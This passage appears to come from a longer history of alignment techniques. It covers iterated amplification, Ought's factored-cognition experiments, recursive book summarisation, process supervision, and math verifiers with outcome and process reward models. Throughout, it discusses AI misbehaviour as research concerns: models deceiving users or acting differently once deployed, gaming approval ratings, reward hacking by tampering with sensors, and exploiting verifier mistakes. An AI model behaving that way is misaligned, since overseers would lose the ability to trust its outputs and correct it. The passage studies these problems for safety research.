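Between the rounds, X trains on applying many different rules twice, until it can do this for a rule it has not seen before. After the second round, it can begin to learn to apply a rule five times in the same way, and H can then use those results to answer questions about ten or eleven applications. In the real system the rounds overlap, because all four processes run continuously.

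### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and his co-authors tested the algorithm on five small computational tasks. X had to apply a rule many times, evaluate a variable defined by a chain of other variables, add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree that contains a given point. A hand-written program replaced the human expert. Problem size grew from 8 to 64, increasing whenever X could predict at least 85% of the composite's answers.

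For comparison, the researchers trained networks directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program, depending on the task. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but the composite produced them, which reduced the expert's labour.

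Christiano and colleagues expected the same saving on realistic tasks, because dividing a problem with help is easier than solving it alone. They also listed four ways in which they had simplified the problem:

- A program divided the questions, so the experiments show nothing about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy ways in which people would do it.
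- A computer could work out the right answer to every question. The method is meant for tasks where neither a computer nor a person can supply the training signal.
- X learned by supervised learning. In many important applications, the authors suspected, they would instead learn a reward function from the composite and train X to maximise it.
- The set of training questions already covered the subquestions that H would ask. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to build such a set.

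The program could also look up basic facts about the context, and the answers were always correct. In the paper's example of a realistic use, a person compares two plans for a transit system. That person could not be sure that passenger forecasts or building costs were correct, and would also have to make value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work as an AI safety technique, described the idea as "in its very early stages".

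### A procedure that disappears

A model trained this way need not reason through the steps its expert used, because X trains on pairs of questions and answers that don't include the subquestions. The 2018 paper describes the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and predicts that the finished model will work in some other way, possibly by finding shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. This flexibility was intentional, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient. Even on the paper's five small tasks, running the decompositions directly as a recursive program was inefficient.

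Only H′ learns from individual steps, by imitating each decision the expert makes, while X learns from the answers those decisions produce. A careful procedure is therefore a reason to trust the answers in the training data, but it does not show how X will reach an answer to a new question. X might learn to predict the composite's answers in training and behave differently elsewhere.

For this reason, Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a separate safeguard in which the composite also inspects the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using tools that partly reveal its internal workings. It could check, for example, that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences. A model that chose outputs by their consequences might give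 its human user simpler and less useful answers to make the user easier to predict.

### Imitating the overseer or pleasing it

Hubinger distinguishes two ways for a model to learn from the composite. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer the composite would give, as X did in the 2018 experiments. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes its own answer, the composite rates it, and the model learns to earn high ratings. Christiano's 2016 account of HCH already included both versions, one based on prediction and the other on maximising a person's evaluation.

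Approval-based amplification is closer to the 2014 rule because the overseer again rates what the agent does. Hubinger suggests a successor to TAMER as one way to train the agent, and notes that verifying myopia here could produce approval-directed agents.

Training a model on human ratings can get more out of it than training it to imitate humans. People often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves, so a model that seeks approval may offer ideas or arguments that no human would have produced. It may also offer ideas that only sound convincing, and if these take years to fail, the method will look better than it is.

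With unlimited data, computing power and model size, imitative amplification leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Approval-based amplification generally leads to a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, and any of those models might game the ratings. Hubinger mentions that the limit is still HCH if the human first considers what they would have answered and then rates the model by how close it came. That rating would also remove the reward for an answer better than the human's own.

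*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes Christiano's replies, illustrates the appeal of imitation. Yudkowsky imagines training a machine to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not add hidden behavior like this, because the person would not.

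Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such an imitation safely. He argued that copying a Go master's style well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating the master, and that an exact imitation of a person would likewise need all of the person's abilities and more. If the imitation were inexact, nobody would know how much of the person's trustworthiness it would keep. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying instead on informed oversight and on ways of finding the situations in which an agent would behave badly. He added that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

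OpenAI later focused mainly on training models that help people evaluate other models. Its *Our approach to alignment research* describes this as the company's main direction and lists iterated amplification as one technique for overseeing harder tasks.

### Whether hard problems come apart

Both versions assume that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The 2018 paper argues that this assumption is modest. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their work. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not split into parts that can be done in parallel. Human organisations also often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have.

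However, choosing the right subquestions can take most of the effort. Someone working on a hard problem usually asks a poor question, learns from the answer why it was poor, and asks a better one. A person thinking for years can do this thousands of times, while each member of a tree has only a short session and passes on only a written answer. Asking a copy "what should I ask next?" doesn't obviously help, since the copy has even less experience with the problem.

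Christiano had raised a similar difficulty in 2016. He asked whether the people in the tree could write a very good textbook on general relativity if each worked for one day and none had ever seen calculus. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread over many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly, which he thought sounded hard.

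He also described the difficulty in general terms as an obstruction, which is a way of dividing all possible policies into a weaker group and a stronger group so that amplifying a policy from the weaker group never produces anything as good as a policy from the stronger one. For example, suppose a person's brain contains a random function that takes a string of bits, and the only way to find its value is to read the person the string at one bit per second. If the procedure lasts N seconds, repeating it any number of times won't give the function's value for a string of N + 1 bits. Christiano considered this harmless if the function is just noise, but serious if it contains knowledge needed to act effectively.

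Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He asked how people who begin the day with arithmetic and have only reached algebra by the end could jointly invent the method, unless they were operating a larger intelligence that none of them understood. In that case, he argued, their good intentions would give them no control over its purpose, just as someone who knows no Chinese, and orders from a restaurant by following written rules for producing Chinese sentences, cannot choose the food.

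Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that do not optimise in these ways, combine them into a more capable system without introducing such a search, and repeat the process. He accepted that the original problem would return if the combined system did run such a search.

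Small errors could also build up. Suppose a question is split in two, and each part is split again, for six levels, giving 64 simple questions. If the model answers each one correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer will be right only about 53% of the time. In the 2018 experiments, the composite at each depth was only slightly less accurate than X was one level down.

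A good decomposition can also catch mistakes. The program for finding distances checked whether the next point X suggested was connected to the last. It sometimes asked X the same question twice and kept the better suggestion, and it returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. Such checks work only where somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Christiano devoted a post in his 2018 collection to the reliability of amplified systems. He expected imperfect copies to make mistakes everywhere, and wanted those mistakes to make a system less competent without making it dangerous.

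Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far intellectual work can be divided. He proposed that they settle this by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them.

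## Factored cognition and the naming of process supervision

Ought had already begun looking for tasks that would settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Amplification assumes that a group can do hard intellectual work even if each member sees only a small part of it. Ought calls this factored cognition, and from 2018 it tested the idea on people.

Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, explain that the small tasks have to be self-contained, so that a worker can do one without knowing what it is for. If the whole task is a hard physics problem, a worker should be able to do their part without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is less strict, since the engineers who design an electric car's brakes know that they are working on a car.

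Short tasks are much easier for a model to learn by imitating people, because training data for them is easy to collect. One reader of the relay write-up pointed out that you can record many people working for ten minutes, but very few working for ten years. If long tasks can't be broken into short ones, developers will have a strong incentive to train their systems some other way. Ought's experiments give evidence about how capable a system built from small pieces of work could be, but not about whether it would stay trustworthy.

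### Programming in ten-minute turns

The relay ran from September to November 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans wrote it up in July 2020. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification paper. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

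The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the 40 relays had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The relays took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so some may have stopped too soon.

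The longest relay passed through 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on it. It still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. The program recorded which digits a number contained, and that line recorded the first digit incorrectly. No player managed to understand the problem, read the code and find the mistake within ten minutes.

A player later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition requires jobs like this, but somebody first has to understand the problem well enough to identify them. Players on several problems spent turns tidying the notes and writing out next steps for whoever came after them.

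Goldhaber thought the experiment supported few conclusions about factored cognition, since the problems, the teams or the software could each have been to blame. The players also had little practice at working this way. In a relay, people work in sequence and can read everything written so far, while amplification uses a tree in which each worker sees a single question. Ought moved to trees in 2019 with Mosaic, a web application that Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as a prototype for dividing questions into smaller ones.

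### Checking an argument one step at a time

The 41 players failed both to finish their work and to check it. Checking is the more important skill for an overseer, who has to judge someone else's work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020, Ought asked whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one when each person sees only one step.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to rebut the argument.

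Each argument came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, judges saw the claim with a few short quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and the subclaims rested on quotations. Some judges saw the claim and its subclaims, and rated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges saw one subclaim with its quotations, and rated how likely that subclaim was.

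The judges had not read the review. At least four of them rated each step of the arguments that Ought analysed, and Ought combined their ratings by taking a chosen percentile. For instance, if four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passes if its combined rating is above a chosen threshold, and the claim passes only if every step does.

Ought chose this strict rule because its priority was to avoid accepting false claims. One implausible step is enough to reject an argument. But the rule also rejects a true claim if judges wrongly reject one of its steps. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps would be accepted only about 66% of the time.

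| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The depth-0 judges were guessing. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Showing judges some of the evidence helped, but there is little sign that the extra layer at depth 2 helped further. The results at depths 1 and 2 differed by one or two claims, and some depth-2 judges were allowed to read more text than the depth-1 judges. Ought concluded that the results did not show a significant difference between depths 1 and 2.

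The figures in the table are also biased upwards, because Ought picked the best percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which almost lets the most sceptical judge decide. With the median rating and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false.

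Ought's human judges scored the steps of a written argument, and a fixed rule turned the scores into a verdict on the whole argument. This was nearly three years before Uesato and colleagues trained models to do something similar for mathematics. Ought's judges had a harder job than the annotators in the mathematics study, who could read a solution from the beginning to find its first mistake. Ought's judges also saw less than the judge in debate, a related safety proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

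### How false claims got through

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more forgiving setting, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which let nine false claims pass. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence. In eight, mostly the same ones, a single step was too complicated to judge reliably.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they sound convincing, but nothing in them connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could see this but couldn't say so, because rebuttals had to be quotations and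 the review had no sentence describing the gap.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but he or she meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised this, but the clues were scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that looks more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but is less than 10% likely given the whole review.

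Twelve true claims were rejected in the same setting, for related reasons. In six cases the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the effect. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

Ought proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals that could make their own claims, but had not yet tried them. It also warned against applying the results to other kinds of claims, because its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, with instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 argument.

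The activists example shows a problem for any method that hides context from the judge. The judges reasoned sensibly from what they were shown, and more careful judges would probably have made the same mistake. An advocate who can choose which quotations a judge sees can cause such mistakes deliberately, and a model that learns to win high ratings for its steps would have a similar opportunity.

### Summarising a book in pieces

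The next large test used a language model as the worker. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) gives alignment as the reason for the work. As models take on harder tasks, people will find it harder to notice subtle problems in the models' output, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether models could help people check it.

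Novels suit the purpose because anybody can understand them but judging a summary of one takes a long time. The labelers who rated summaries for Wu and colleagues needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as they needed for one of the small tasks into which the researchers divided the work.

The procedure has three stages:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
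2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
3. The program keeps joining and the model keeps summarising until a single summary remains. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needs two more levels above those.

The same model does every task. At each level, its input also includes as many of its summaries of earlier parts of the book as fit, so that it has context for each passage.

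Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used those comparisons to train it further with a reward model, the method used for the backflipping robot in 2017. Each summary was a separate episode, so a summary of chapter 3 received no reward for making the final summary of the book look better. This is myopic optimisation applied to whole summaries instead of single moves. The reward for each summary depended on the finished text, so the training supervised the process of summarizing the book but used outcome supervision for each passage.

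Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task. Unlike the networks in the 2018 experiments, the trained model still works through all the pieces when it summarises a new book. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it through the tree of intermediate summaries to the passage it came from.

To test the model, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which was about the average score for the human summaries according to OpenAI, and about 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Many read like a list of events,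 and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

### Errors that build up

Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than the model's work on any individual task. Wu and colleagues explain that mistakes at each level carry over into the next, so errors accumulate in the final summary.

Their clearest example comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it obvious that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A summariser one level up would have no evidence of the mistake and might present the proposal as the most important event in the chapter.

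The labelers' instructions made this sort of mistake harder to catch. Labelers had to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the bottom level meant other summaries, so a faithful summary of a false summary deserved a high rating. The researchers would have preferred labelers to judge every summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original where something seemed wrong. Ratings at the top of the tree would then have measured what the researchers wanted. They chose the simpler method because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the alternative would have complicated the labelers' work.

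Better summaries at every step would not solve all of this. The last chapter of a mystery novel may reveal that a detail in the second was crucial, long after the model has left that detail out of its summary. Growing resentment between two characters may appear in small signs throughout the book, each too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues left open which kinds of tasks people can divide successfully.

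Training on the upper levels was also difficult. A model trained only on the first section of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last and most heavily trained of these full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. One possible cause was that labelers agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries, so errors at lower levels also damaged the training signal at higher levels.

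The model also did not always rely only on the text it was given. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort, which it must have learned in its earlier training. Splitting a task into small pieces limits what a human worker can know about the whole, but a language model may already have been trained on the book.

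### "Supervise Process, not Outcomes"

By 2022, Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and read scientific papers. That April, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained the thinking behind it in the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which gave the distinction its present name. They wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, who was then working on the mathematics paper at DeepMind.

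Stuhlmüller and Byun begin with why people trust a piece of work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space, though nobody had launched one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. An archaeologist who dates a stone tool by the layer of sediment around it can never check the answer directly. In both cases, confidence comes from the method. To build an AI system that earns trust the same way, designers have to break long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, and collect human examples or ratings for each. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem and identify it with factored cognition.

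Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument for process supervision is that it could make AI useful for tasks where results are scarce or missing, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades, choosing a policy for governing AI or doing alignment research. Training on results works best when they arrive quickly and in large numbers, as they do for a program that keeps people watching videos, persuades them in a short conversation or designs toxic molecules. If developers can only train on results, AI will improve faster at tasks like these than at forecasting, policy and alignment research. This worried Stuhlmüller and Byun because they expected to need AI's help with the slower-improving tasks to handle the arrival of powerful AI. A system that learned from judgements of its reasoning could provide that help without developers having to wait decades for results.

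The other argument is about safety and starts from reward hacking and tampering. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect capable systems to put more and more effort into raising whatever developers measure, even if the easiest way is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution. They argue that designers may avoid this if they understand every component's role and have good reasons to expect each component to perform it. If a component is not scored on the final result, faking that result does not raise its score.

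Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", which is a little too strong. Each component still earns a rating for its own step, and Ought's film judges had shown that people approve bad steps when the relevant context is missing. Stuhlmüller and Byun also note that training always adjusts a neural network's internals according to what makes the whole network perform well. Dividing up a task makes the opaque parts smaller but doesn't make them transparent. They still consider smaller parts worthwhile, because a small component with little memory has less room for knowledge hidden from its designers.

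### The pull of end-to-end training

The essay concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. End-to-end training means adjusting all the parts of a system together to improve the final score. Suppose a question-answering system has one component that writes search queries, another that picks out relevant passages and a third that composes the answer. If a developer trains all three together on the quality of the answer, the first may start writing queries that raise the score by helping the third but look like nonsense, so nobody can check them any longer.

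Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at an expert level. One of its networks appears to model how the game changes after each move. Because DeepMind trained MuZero's networks together to win, that network doesn't have to represent the game in any way a person would recognise. They add that researchers in computer vision and language processing started with structured systems and then abandoned them for end-to-end ones, which perform far better on standard tests.

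They nevertheless hoped that a process-based system could stay process-based. One component might propose adjusting some weights simply because this improves the overall results, and another would reject the proposal because every part must have a role that makes sense by itself. The authors admitted that this protection is narrower than the pull toward outcome-based systems, since it applies only to individual systems and needs a fairly clear line between components that have such a role and those that don't.

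In the comments, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people running the system would include such a rule, since anyone who deploys a product is under strong pressure to optimise it for the result they want. He thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on price. A company that builds robot arms could train one large network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose movement network. The second option may be much cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training the two networks.

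Another reader replied that optimising for results alone is risky for the company too. A system that scores well in training may behave badly in a new situation, and if its makers don't know how it gets its results, they can't predict when this will happen. The reader thought this would worry the makers even if they gave no thought to catastrophic risks. The reply shows that companies have a selfish reason to care about process. But it covers only failures that hurt the company, and a system that games its measure will look like a success as long as the company relies on that measure.

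A later commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe. If you know what a system was trained to achieve and in what environment, you may be able to predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. The commenter suggested that people might better spend their limited supervision time describing the desired outcome more precisely.

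Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect process supervision to prevail in every case. But they thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to switch to it for the most important uses, and could do so only if somebody had already worked out how.

### Process supervision at work

Ought published some of that practical knowledge in January 2023 in *Iterated Decomposition*, by Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues. They use the term "process supervision" for methods that rely on intermediate steps people can understand, whether the model imitates human steps or earns rewards for steps that humans endorse. They trace the approach to Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents, the 2022 essay and the paper by Uesato and colleagues.

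Their method resembles ordinary debugging. A developer splits a task into a few calls to a language model, runs the program on examples with known answers, finds the step that went wrong and improves it or splits it further. One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and asked a language model to answer from it. This gave the right answer for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did use a placebo, and each time the method had failed to pick the paragraph that stated this most clearly.

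The researchers wrote a new program that imitated two things they did themselves when reading a paper. It listed the groups of patients in the trial and checked whether any of them had received a placebo. It also applied the placebo question to each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%. From the record of intermediate steps, the researchers could see that almost all of the improvement came from the separate paragraphs, while the checks on patient groups were repeatedly inconclusive. They could not have learned this from a final score. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was 94% accurate, but on the harder task of describing the placebo it was right for only 10% of 20 trials, compared with 25% for the old method and 65% for the new one.

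The team developed a program for answering questions about medical trials, then tested it on 100 questions about language-processing papers, where it raised accuracy from 38% to 69%. The introduction gives the danger that models trained on outcomes will learn to deceive their users as a reason for the work, but the case studies measure accuracy and do not test for deception. They also relied on outcomes more than the name "process supervision" suggests, since the developers always had the correct answers and used them to decide which steps to change. The same method would be harder to apply to the decades-long forecasts that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind.

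Reppert and colleagues believed that process supervision was ahead at the time because language models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They did not expect this to last. They wrote that without better tools for building and checking multi-step systems, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

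## Verifiers for mathematics and the first comparison of the two kinds of feedback

Step-level reward models have a second origin, independent of approval-directed agents. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI wanted language models to solve more school mathematics problems, so they trained a second model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. They cite none of Christiano's work. The nearest precedents they discuss are a method for ranking a language model's contributions to a story and another group's method for ranking solutions to word problems.

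### A hundred attempts at each problem

Cobbe and colleagues first paid people to write 8,500 math word problems, which they published as GSM8K. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution in ordinary English. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many cookies each person eats. The team kept 1,000 problems for testing.

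A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, but the largest version of GPT-3 failed most of them, even after training on worked solutions. The models of the time could not go back and correct a mistake, so one error could ruin the rest of a solution. Accuracy improved only slowly as models grew. Extending the trend, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters (its adjustable numerical settings) to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

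They therefore trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct:

1. They trained a generator on the human-written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because longer training made its attempts too similar to one another.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
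3. The verifier learned to predict those labels.

To answer a test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N selection, with N = 100. It helps because even a weak generator will often produce at least one right answer in many attempts. If the generator solves a problem on only 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The verifier then has to identify a right solution, which is usually easier than writing one.

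A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Adding the verifier therefore improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its system solved 55% of the test problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

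Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This is a mild form of reward hacking. It can happen without further training of the generator, because choosing the highest-scoring solution out of thousands also selects for the verifier's mistakes. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough rules of thumb.

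Cobbe and colleagues' standard verifier gave a score after every token, even though every token in a solution carried the same label. It learned more slowly than a verifier that gave one score at the end, but it eventually performed better. They thought the extra predictions encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout a solution instead of memorising final answers. OpenAI therefore had a model that scored partial solutions before it had any labels for individual steps.

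Cobbe and colleagues aimed for accuracy, which they measured as the share of test problems with a correct final answer. They acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, but both their labels and their test counted these solutions as correct.

### Step labels by matching

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) labelled individual steps without needing people to read the solutions. They sampled many solutions to each problem and treated every step of a solution with the right answer as correct. If a step in a failed solution matched none of these, they labelled it and every later step incorrect. In their example, the successful solutions calculate 7, then 9, then 18, so a failed solution that calculates 8 is labelled incorrect from that step on.

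These labels require only computing time, but they still come from final answers. If a solution has two errors that cancel, like the one about the pens, every step counts as correct. A sound step in an unusual approach counts as incorrect if no successful solution used it.

The labels made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K. They raised the share of problems solved from 30.6% to 30.9% with the weakest of three OpenAI models and from 68.9% to 70.2% with the next, but lowered it from 82.3% to 81.5% with the strongest. Li and colleagues suspected that the strongest model already wrote good steps and had little to gain. But among solutions with correct answers, the labels reduced the share containing unnecessary steps from 31% to 20%.

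### Two questions about an unfinished solution

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind combined the two lines of work. They took GSM8K and the verifier from OpenAI's mathematics team, and the idea for their comparison from the safety researchers, citing Ought's April 2022 essay for the distinction between process and outcomes.

They trained two kinds of verifier, which they called reward models. Both are language models that read a problem and a solution, and predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. They differ in what the prediction is about:

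- An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Its training labels compare the final answer with the reference answer, so all the steps of one solution get the same label.
- A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Its training labels come from people who have read the steps.

An ORM has to predict the ending of a solution from its opening. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed what it learns to predict. Suppose that several sampled solutions share the same first two steps, and let yᵢ be 1 if solution i ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. If the model gives this opening the score v, training on squared error tries to minimise

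Σ(v − yᵢ)²

The sum is smallest when v equals the average of the yᵢ. If ten solutions share the opening and six of them end correctly, the best score is 0.6. An ideal ORM therefore gives the probability that a solution with this opening will reach the right answer. In reinforcement learning this is called a value, the return an agent can expect from its current position.

That probability also depends on the model that finishes the solution. If a generator starts a hard problem correctly but usually goes wrong later, an ORM should give the start a low score and a PRM should give it a high score. The names have since become standard, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) defines a PRM more loosely, as a model that scores each step.

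The table shows where the labels differ by applying the two definitions to the model's solution to the face-mask problem, in which a man called Tyrion uses 12 masks in two days. Uesato and colleagues chose this solution as a particularly bad one.

| What the model wrote | ORM label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|
| Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", a day contains two days, and 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
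| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

If the model had instead calculated 6 × 3 = 18 in the second line, all three ORM labels would be "incorrect", including the one for the first line, which is correct, but the PRM labels would stay the same.

### Marking the first major mistake

To get the step labels, DeepMind showed annotators a problem, the reference solution and a solution written by a model. The annotators marked the first major mistake, as in the pens example, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

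The second part of this definition requires annotators to look ahead, because an accurate calculation can still be a major mistake if it commits the solution to the wrong approach. However, a true statement that doesn't advance the solution is not a mistake, so these labels don't show whether a step was useful.

Of 91 candidates, 21 became annotators after a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21 because those four disagreed too often with the others. This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so that the annotators would spend their time on difficult cases. They had at first also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, but found it hard to explain precisely what they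 wanted.

This is a small amount of data for a large language model, so the researchers built the PRM by starting with the finished ORM and adjusting it slightly using the step labels, rather than training it from scratch. They were therefore comparing an ORM with the same ORM after some additional training on human judgements, which may be one reason the two performed so similarly.

### Three ways to train the solver

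The model that wrote the solutions had 70 billion parameters and started in one of two ways. In the outcome-based version, it was given five worked examples and otherwise learned only from final answers. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which show what to write at every step. Imitation needs hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, whereas a final answer is one to four tokens long.

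Uesato and colleagues then improved these models by expert iteration, which alternates between two stages. The system first searches for solutions that are better than the model's usual ones, and then trains the model to imitate them. They compared three kinds of search:

1. In final-answer RL, the model writes 96 complete solutions and the system keeps ones with the right final answer. Other researchers had introduced this method earlier in 2022 under the name Self-Taught Reasoner.
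2. In ORM-RL, the model writes 96 complete solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest ORM score.
3. In PRM-RL, the model writes 96 versions of the next step only. The system keeps the one with the highest PRM score and continues from there, until it reaches a final answer or has written 15 steps.

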